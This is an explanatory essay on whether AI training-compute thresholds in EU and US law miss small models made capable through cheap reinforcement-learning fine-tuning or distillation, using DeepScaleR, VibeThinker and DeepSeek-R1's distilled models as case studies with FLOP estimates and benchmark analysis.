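# Cheap reinforcement-learning fine-tunes and the limits of training-compute thresholds

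## What compute thresholds measure and why cheap fine-tuning is a problem for them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or proposed law attaches duties to an AI model or its developer. Depending on the law, the developer may have to tell a regulator that the model exists, test it for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents. The two main thresholds are 10^25 arithmetic operations, set by the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26, set by California and New York (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026).

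Lawmakers chose these thresholds when the most capable models were, with few exceptions, those trained with the most computation. Since 2025, researchers have shown that a small model can match far larger ones on a single task after a short extra round of training. That round uses so little computation that it adds almost nothing to the total counted toward either threshold. How much this matters depends on what a threshold is for and what the computation achieves.

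### Counting the computation

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction with the text that actually followed, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The text is split into tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one, and a large training run processes trillions of them. The calculations consist of multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is measured in FLOP per second.

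For the neural networks behind today's language models, a rule of thumb gives the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, of which about 2 (one multiplication and one addition) go to making a prediction and about 4 to working out the corrections. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a little under two-thirds of the European threshold and about a sixteenth of the Californian one. With twice as much text, the model would cross the European threshold but stay far below the Californian one.

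Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week at its full rated speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). The model just described would occupy a thousand such chips for about 33 weeks, and for longer in practice, because chips rarely reach their rated speed. Guidelines to the EU's Act include a method that multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses this method and counts 32 extra chips that only scored the models' answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. The formula 6ND, applied to the model in training, would have left those chips out.

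### Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from much of the internet and any other sources the developer can obtain. Researchers track its progress using the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Traditionally, nearly all the compute goes into this stage, which produces a model with broad knowledge but no particular skill at following instructions.

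Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained base model on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Its compute is calculated the same way, with a much smaller D. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute. The highest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model that used twice as much compute for fine-tuning as for pretraining. Those figures date from 2024, before the large laboratories put much compute into reinforcement learning.

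Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without giving it examples to copy. The model attempts a problem, usually many times, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. With a verifiable reward, another program computes the score without human grading, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running code to see whether it passes its tests. An RL fine-tune is a model that has been trained this way after its earlier training. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters writes a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each. Writing takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and learning from the results takes another 6, so the total is 8 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^10, or 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Three A100s could do that in about a week at rated speed.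 The European threshold is about 18,000 times higher.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the student performs only slightly worse than the teacher. For reasoning tasks, the developer can simply fine-tune the student on worked solutions generated by the teacher. A worked solution carries much more information than a mark of right or wrong, so the student needs fewer attempts, but the method depends on a teacher that someone has already paid for.

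### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators based thresholds on training compute mainly because it helped predict how capable a model would be. Researchers had found that a model's loss falls predictably as its training compute rises, a relation known as a scaling law, and models with lower loss tended to do better at almost everything. A regulator could therefore look for the most capable models among those trained with the most compute, without testing every model on the market.

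Compute also has administrative advantages. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists several: nobody can train a model without compute, it is objective and quantifiable, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. A score on a test of ability has few of these properties, since the developer learns it only once the model exists and can choose the test. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the statute requires the department to weigh similar criteria when it considers changes to the state's definitions: whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

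Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in computing time and one of 10^26 about $70 million. Those costs keep university groups and most start-ups below a threshold set at either level, so they don't need an explicit exemption.

Outsiders could check a developer's training-compute figure, because compute providers record which customers used how many chips and for how long. So far, though, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on what developers report about themselves, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and none has set up an independent technical means of verifying it.

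### The defence of compute as a first filter

The most careful defence of thresholds, by Heim and Koessler at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, is a modest one. They argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect and the errors add up, so compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". (The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in the same year that the relation between compute and risk is too unstable to build a law on.) Heim and Koessler defend compute as a cheap way for regulators to separate the few models that deserve a closer look from the many that almost certainly do not. Models above the threshold then undergo capability tests and risk assessments, which determine the safeguards the developer must adopt.

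The duties a threshold triggers by itself should therefore be light, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. A developer may have to take some precautions until the tests are done, but should be free to drop them if the tests find nothing. Heim and Koessler point to similar filters in other fields. American environmental regulators first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carry out a full risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act applies extra scrutiny to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

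They would count only pretraining compute, because the scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning adds very little to the total, and downstream developers fine-tune the same model so often that measuring every version would be impractical. They knew that later training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They therefore proposed setting the threshold to allow for such gains, perhaps with a tenfold safety margin, and testing models in their improved form.

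The other position is Heim and Koessler's forecast that enhancements after pretraining would not let models "leapfrog" others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. If everyone can apply the same enhancements, and large models benefit from them at least as much as small ones, then models pretrained with more compute remain more capable, and a compute threshold still works as a filter.

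The forecast has held up only in part. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a counterpart that had received additional reasoning training. With a small amount of extra compute, the score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Some of that gain came from letting o1 work longer on each question rather than from training. In a later comparison, GPT-4o and its successor o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Pretraining loss does not reflect such a gain because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring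 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Pretraining still matters. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, but that more compute in initial training continues to help. GPT-4o was a large general model before developers trained it to reason. Its history shows that a count of pretraining compute can miss a big difference between two models of similar origin, but not whether a small model can overtake a large one.

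### The argument from cheap fine-tuning

The case against thresholds can take the form of a short argument:

1. A model that does one narrow task well can be dangerous, however poor it is at everything else.
2. A small model can reach the level of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, on such a task.
3. Bringing it to that level takes little compute.
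4. Therefore a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models.

Each premise needs its own evidence, and people often offer evidence for one as though it settled the others.

Benchmark scores cannot establish that a narrow model can be dangerous, because that is a claim about harm. Policymakers have accepted the claim in at least one field. The US executive order of October 2023, which introduced the 10^26 threshold and which the next administration revoked, set a second threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates the compute an attacker would need to carry out several harmful campaigns. It finds that the compute used for a single academic experiment in biomedicine would be enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. This is good evidence for harms that depend on volume,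 such as floods of fake text, images and cloned voices, but it has much less bearing on harms that need rare expertise, where the difficulty is getting one thing right.

Whether a small model can match a frontier model on a narrow task is an experimental question, and the best-known experiments are in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward requires this kind of checking, and dangerous tasks vary in how easily success can be checked. When the task is to attack a test computer, a program can confirm success and supply a reward thousands of times an hour. Testing whether a pathogen would spread takes weeks of laboratory work, because no program can confirm it. The argument holds only if a single task satisfies all three premises, so it isn't enough to show that a small model excels at competition problems and that some unrelated task is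 dangerous.

The premise that fine-tuning takes little compute looks the most secure, but it depends on what one counts. The 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP in the example above cover only the final round of training. Cumulative compute also includes the base model's pretraining and every other round. If the 7-billion-parameter model had been pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, its cumulative compute would be about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a thousand times that of the final round but only a sixteenth of the European threshold. In distillation, a student model trained with very little compute may owe its skill to a teacher model far above every threshold, and legislators have to decide whether any of the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total.

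Even if all three premises hold for some task, they show only that the filter lets some dangerous models through. Heim and Koessler accept this. They write that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they look to other laws to deal with part of them. But a first filter's misses are more serious than its false alarms. Later tests will clear a harmless model that the filter flags, with some wasted effort, but a dangerous model that it misses gets no further tests. The case for using compute as a first filter can therefore withstand many false alarms, but misses weaken it much more, so the evidence has to establish how many misses there are and how serious they are.

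### Three ways to stay out of reach

Critics of thresholds tend to group together cases that have different causes and call for different remedies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) sorts the legal loopholes by technique, including fine-tuning and distillation. Sorting cases by where the base model's training compute falls relative to the threshold is more useful for judging the thresholds themselves.

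The clearest case is a cheap fine-tune of a small model, which stays below the threshold at every stage. The base model is under it and the fine-tune adds only a fraction of a percent to the compute used, so even a law that counts cumulative compute would not cover the result. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such models would also catch a very large number of harmless ones. *Small models, big threats* similarly concludes that limits on access to compute, if set low enough to block harmful campaigns, would disrupt a great deal of ordinary academic and business work.

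A large open model, one whose parameters anyone may download, may well have crossed the compute threshold already, in which case its developer has notified the regulator and tested it. For a few thousand dollars, a downstream modifier, meaning a person or company that fine-tunes a model someone else trained, can then change what the model can do. The threshold has worked as designed, since cumulative compute is above it throughout, but the duties fell on the original developer and the tests examined the original version. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards built into a model, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026), although controls that a platform runs around the model may survive. The EU has a special rule for modifiers, which compares the compute they add with the compute used to train the base model. Heim and Koessler propose that the original developer fine-tune the model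 during testing to find out how much ability others could draw from it. This works to the extent that the developer's testers are as skilled and determined as the people who will later download the model.

In the last case, a developer may train a general frontier model so efficiently that it never reaches the threshold. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, and said that Anthropic had favoured a threshold of 10^25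 FLOP for large developers since June. With that tenfold cut, the law would again cover many efficient frontier models, but the 7-billion-parameter model would still be below the new threshold by a factor of sixteen.

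## Two small maths models: DeepScaleR and VibeThinker

The best-documented cases of a small model catching up with a much larger one after cheap training come from competition mathematics. In February 2025 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had outscored o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a well-known exam after about $4,500 of training. That November the Chinese social-media company Weibo reported that another 1.5-billion-parameter model had beaten DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, on three maths tests after about $7,800 of training. Both groups used reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward and versions of the same algorithm.

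### Group relative policy optimisation

A reward is useful mainly in comparison with how well the model usually does on the problem. The model should learn more from a correct solution to a problem it nearly always fails than from one to a problem it nearly always solves. Proximal policy optimisation, an older and widely used method, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate the usual result. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), instead has the language model attempt the same problem several times and uses the average reward as the estimate. Doing without the second model saves a good deal of memory and computation.

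Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer.
2. A checking program gives each solution a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program works out each solution's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in solutions with a negative advantage less likely.

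For solution i with reward r_i, the advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

If a model writes eight solutions and two reach the right answer, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.6. The update therefore pushes the probability of each correct solution up three times as hard as it pushes the probability of each wrong one down. Every token in a solution shares the same advantage, so a mistake in a solution that reaches the right answer also becomes more likely. This should matter little over many problems, because mistakes are more common in wrong solutions.

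If seven of the eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +0.4 and the wrong one has −2.6. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A GRPO run therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time, and choosing them is much of the skill.

Two safeguards keep the updates small. The first limits how far a single batch of solutions can move the probability of any token. If the limit is 20% and a token in a correct solution had a probability of 0.30, raising that probability above 0.36 does not further improve the training objective. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's predictions drift from those of a fixed reference copy.

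In DeepSeek's original experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 64 solutions to each question, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and its score on a standard set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per problem than other methods because it calculates a solution's advantage only by comparing it with the other solutions to the same problem. Writing these solutions takes a large part of the training compute, and longer solutions take more.

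### DeepScaleR

The Berkeley group, called the Agentica project, released DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview on 10 February 2025 with its data, code and training logs, according to the project's code page, DeepScaleR (2025). The group started from a small maths model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Because of that fine-tuning, the model could produce long chains of reasoning before the Berkeley group began its own training.

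The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), an exam for strong high-school students. According to Vals AI's *AIME*, there are two papers a year, each with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The median student answers between four and six questions correctly. Whole-number answers make the exam easy to mark by computer, and old papers make good training material.

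To train DeepScaleR, Luo, Tan and colleagues collected about 40,000 maths problems, including AIME problems from 1984 to 2023. They used one of Google's models to extract answers from official solutions, removed duplicates, checked for overlap with the test problems and dropped questions that a program could not mark. According to FriendliAI's *DeepScaleR Overview*, the reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 for anything else.

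Long solutions were the main obstacle. Luo and colleagues estimated that copying DeepSeek-R1's procedure, with solutions of 32,000 tokens or more and about 8,000 training steps, would take at least 70,000 hours of A100 time even for a model this small. They cut the cost by starting with short solutions and raising the limit in stages:

- **8,000 tokens.** For the first 1,040 steps the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems per step, on eight A100 chips. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 22.9% to 33%.
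- **16,000 tokens.** For the next 480 steps it wrote 16 solutions per problem, on 32 chips.
- **24,000 tokens.** The same set-up continued with a higher limit, and most of the remaining gain came within 200 steps.

The whole run took about 3,800 A100-hours, roughly an eighteenth of the estimate for the direct approach. The finished model scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, compared with 28.8% for its base model.

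Whether DeepScaleR overtook o1-preview depends on whose figure for o1-preview one uses. Luo and colleagues put it at 40.0%, but OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives 44.6%, slightly above DeepScaleR's score. The same announcement gives 74.4% for the full version of o1. DeepScaleR therefore roughly matched o1-preview, which was then five months old, but scored 31 points below the full o1, which OpenAI had already released.

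### VibeThinker-1.5B

Weibo's model scored much higher. It started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the Alibaba model that DeepSeek had also used to make DeepScaleR's base. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

The Weibo team fine-tuned the model to try many approaches before reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes writes one. They saved copies of the model during fine-tuning and tested them on algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. For each field, they kept the copy most likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. They then averaged the parameters of the four copies to make one model.

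For the reinforcement learning they modified GRPO to concentrate on problems that the model solves about half the time. The modified algorithm multiplies every advantage by a weight:

w = exp(−λD), where D = p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5)

Here p is the share of correct solutions in the group, and λ controls how strongly the weight favours uncertain problems. If λ is 1, a problem that the model solves in four of eight attempts has a weight of 1, while two correct attempts give 0.88 and seven give 0.73. The team trained the model on maths with a limit of 16,000 tokens, then 32,000, and finished with programming problems.

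Both parts together took about 3,900 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $7,800 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The team estimates that the equivalent stages of DeepSeek-R1's training cost $294,000. Neither figure includes pretraining.

VibeThinker-1.5B scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 on three maths tests: 80.3% against 79.8% on AIME 2024, 74.4% against 70.0% on AIME 2025, and 50.4% against 41.7% on problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Before this training, the Alibaba model had scored 6.7%, 4.3% and 0.6% on the same tests.

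On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, however, VibeThinker scored 46.7%, far below DeepSeek-R1's 71.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small model may have too few parameters to hold that much general knowledge. They list a GPQA score of 20.5% for DeepScaleR, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. OpenAI reported 73.3% for o1-preview, more than 50 points above DeepScaleR, although the two were nearly level on AIME.

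### The compute used

DeepScaleR used 3,800 A100-hours, or about 22.6 weeks on one chip. At the A100's full rated speed of 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP a week, that comes to 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP. This is an upper limit, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data when a model generates text one token at a time.

Counting tokens gives a much lower figure. If the last stage lasted 200 steps, the model generated about 2.5 million solutions during the run. If every solution had reached its stage's length limit, the total would be about 3.4 × 10^10 tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model would need about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, a tenth of the figure from chip time. The formula leaves out some of the extra computation for long texts, so the true amount could be somewhat higher.

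The same chip-time calculation for VibeThinker-1.5B, with an H800 rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second, gives at most 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Pretraining the Alibaba model that both projects build on took far more. The 6ND formula, with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, gives 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting some further training on mathematical text.

| Training | FLOP | How far below 10^25 | How far below 10^26 |
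|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | at most 4.3 × 10^21 | 2,300 times | 23,000 times |
| VibeThinker-1.5B, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | at most 1.4 × 10^22 | 700 times | 7,000 times |
| Pretraining of the shared Alibaba model | 1.7 × 10^23 | 60 times | 600 times |

Even on the higher estimates, each model's cumulative compute is less than a fiftieth of the European threshold. A tenfold error in counting the reinforcement learning would still leave both below it. The largest item missing from the table is the compute DeepSeek used to train R1, the model from which DeepScaleR's base was distilled.

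### How solid the scores are

The AIME has 30 questions each year, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. DeepScaleR's 43.1% is about 13 correct answers, and the two figures for o1-preview, 40.0% and 44.6%, are 12 and a little over 13. VibeThinker leads DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 exam by about a sixth of a question.

Chance also has a large effect on scores. A language model picks each token partly at random, and a number called the seed determines the random picks. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the seed. On small tests such as AIME, the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

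They then retested DeepScaleR and its base under identical conditions, averaging ten runs. The base scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, almost exactly what the Berkeley group had reported, but DeepScaleR scored 37.0%, not the reported 43.1%. The gain from reinforcement learning was about 8 points, a little over half the reported 14. The gain was about as large on AIME 2025, where the score rose from 22.3% to 30.3%, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to one exam.

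Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several other models that research groups had made from the same base with reinforcement learning. Unlike DeepScaleR, most were no better than the base. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, none of which appeared in the retest. Two other models improved on the 2024 exam but hardly at all on the 2025 one. Cheap reinforcement learning can work, but in early 2025 it often failed, so someone planning to use it for harm could not have counted on succeeding at the first attempt.

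VibeThinker's scores are averages over 64 attempts per problem, so the seed matters much less. They are still Weibo's own measurements, and the scores for rival models come from earlier publications and may have been measured with other settings. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 seems fair. Vals AI, an independent evaluator, ran R1 eight times on the 2024 and 2025 exams and got a combined score of 74.0%, close to the 74.9% average of the two figures Weibo used. VibeThinker, which is less than a four-hundredth of R1's size, averaged 77.4%, a lead of about one question in thirty over Vals AI's result for R1.

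### Whether the models had seen the questions

Old exam papers are widely available online, so a model's pretraining data may include the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for signs of this in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by giving each model the first 60% of a problem and checking whether it could complete the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
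|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The Alibaba model also gave the correct answer to more than half of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, which is hard to explain unless it had seen them before. Llama, a Meta model of similar size, almost never answered them correctly. AIME 2025 took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the zero on that exam is to be expected if memory explains the other results.

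Memorisation can also make a training method look better than it is. Other researchers had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement.

The tests used models with 7 billion parameters, not the 1.5-billion-parameter version behind DeepScaleR and VibeThinker, but the smaller model probably saw similar text in training. The AIME 2024 scores of DeepScaleR and VibeThinker are therefore doubtful, as is DeepScaleR's 87.8% on MATH-500.

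Xu and colleagues reply that their base model dates from September 2024, before the 2025 AIME and HMMT problems came out, and that VibeThinker beat DeepSeek-R1 on both. This is a good argument about the base model, but it doesn't cover the fine-tuning data, which the team assembled later. They removed any training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but this can miss reworded or translated problems. A test on problems newer than all the training data would settle the matter, and Weibo's next model underwent something close to one.

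### VibeThinker-3B and the frontier in 2026

In June 2026 Weibo released a version with 3 billion parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that it scored 94.3% on AIME 2026. They also report that, in programming contests from late April and May 2026, its programs passed all the hidden tests on 123 of 128 first attempts, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Flash (124) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (122). The contests took place within two months of the report, so few if any of the problems can have been in the training data.

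A comparison of the three small models with larger ones shows how quickly the standard moved. All the scores are percentages, as Weibo's two reports list them:

| Model | Released | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 70.0 | 41.7 | 71.5 |
| DeepScaleR | February 2025 | 31.5 | 19.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 87.5 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
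| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 94.6 | 88.3 | 85.7 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | November 2025 | 74.4 | 50.4 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 91.9 |
| VibeThinker-3B | June 2026 | 91.4 | 89.3 | 70.2 |

VibeThinker-1.5B beat a version of DeepSeek-R1 that was already ten months old. DeepSeek's May update to R1 scored 13 points higher than VibeThinker-1.5B on AIME 2025 and 29 points higher on HMMT. In June 2026, the 3-billion-parameter model roughly matched GPT-5, also ten months old, on HMMT and on a set of 400 olympiad problems, but trailed Gemini 3 Pro on both. Each Weibo model had reached the competition-maths frontier of about ten months earlier, which falls short of parity with the current frontier but is still remarkable for models of this size.

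AIME can no longer measure how far ahead the frontier is. Vals AI stopped running it on new models after the best score reached 98.1% in April 2026, and in November LLM Reference's score tracker, *AIME 2026*, listed a top score of 99.2% on that year's exam. Because the top scores are so near 100%, a score of 94.3% looks close to the frontier however large the difference in ability.

The 3-billion-parameter model is also weaker evidence that such training is cheap. The researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, notes that Weibo did not disclose the chip-hours or the cost, and did not test how much each stage contributed. The training was also more elaborate. Stronger models wrote the worked solutions, the model then went through reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science in turn, and the team trained it again on its own best solutions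 from those stages. DeepScaleR had kept costs down by starting with short solutions, but doing so here damaged the model's ability to reason at length, so the team had to allow 64,000 tokens from the outset.

Still, arithmetic rules out a run anywhere near the thresholds. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a 3-billion-parameter model would have to generate and train on about 420 trillion tokens to use 10^25 FLOP. That is more than 20 times the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2.5.

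These models lack breadth. Xu and colleagues propose that the ability to reason through a problem with a checkable answer can fit into a small number of parameters, whereas factual knowledge needs many. Their results are consistent with this, since the 3-billion-parameter model is almost level with Gemini 3 Pro on the latest maths exams but more than 20 points behind it on GPQA, a set of science questions. However, size alone doesn't determine how well a model does on GPQA. They also report that a general-purpose Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters scored 76.2%, more than the original DeepSeek-R1.

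Raschka reports that the model's documentation recommends it for maths, programming and science problems with verifiable answers. Weibo did not train it to use software tools or work as a coding agent. Breaking into a computer network takes both, so high scores on maths exams and programming contests are poor evidence that a model this small could do it.

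## Distillation: DeepSeek-R1's small models and s1

Before the Berkeley group began training DeepScaleR, DeepSeek had fine-tuned the base model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which raised its AIME 2024 score from about 7% to 29%. Reinforcement learning then added 8 to 14 points, probably with more compute than the fine-tuning used. Copying a stronger model is often the cheapest way to make a small one good at something, but someone has to train the stronger model first. A threshold on the small model's compute means little unless the law specifies whether the stronger model's training counts.

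### How a reasoning trace becomes training data

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. This working, the reasoning trace, includes false starts and checks as well as the steps that lead to the answer. To pass the skill on, a developer collects questions, has the teacher write a trace and an answer for each, throws out the bad ones and fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining text token by token. The student's loss on a trace of T tokens is:

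L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's t-th token, given the question and all the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 90% adds 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore corrects the student most where the teacher produced a token the student would hardly ever have produced.

A 5,000-token trace from the teacher gives the student 5,000 corrections, one per token, whereas GRPO gives a whole solution one score. The student can also learn from problems it has never solved.

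"Distillation" originally referred more narrowly to a method, published in 2015, in which the student learned to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's version as a form of synthetic data, which developers usually obtain through the stronger model's paid API. Because the teacher's text is enough to train the student, anyone who can query a teacher can build a training set.

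### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek released six distilled models with R1 in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), their training set had 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in maths and programming. An intermediate version of R1 generated several solutions to each problem, and the team kept only those that were correct, readable and in a single language. The other 200,000 or so samples covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and came partly from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model.

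The team fine-tuned open models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama) on this set, going through it two or three times, with no reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
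| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, though it did much worse than GPT-4o on science questions and programming. The 7-billion-parameter student roughly matched GPT-4o on science and beat it on the other three tests. None of the six students matched the teacher on any of the four tests.

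### Reinforcement learning against distillation

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. The team took Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32-billion-parameter student, and trained it directly with GRPO on maths, programming and science problems. Each of the 10,000 or more steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. The two finished models differ in how they learned to reason, but not in size or pretraining:

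| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The gap on AIME is nearly eight questions out of thirty. DeepSeek averaged scores over 64 attempts at each question, so chance cannot explain it. Memorised questions cannot easily explain it either, since both models share a base. Even the 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 55.5% on AIME, compared with 47.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning.

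The distilled model's own training also took less compute than the reinforcement-learning run. Three passes through 4.3 billion tokens take 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.3 × 10^10), or 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The reinforcement-learning run produced at least 5.1 million solutions. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, the run took about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and more if they were longer.

Reinforcement learning without a teacher worked much better on a large model than on small ones. It raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model from 15.6% to 77.9%. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and scores barely improved. A later attempt on a 7-billion-parameter maths model succeeded but reached only 22.3%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that going beyond existing abilities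 may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

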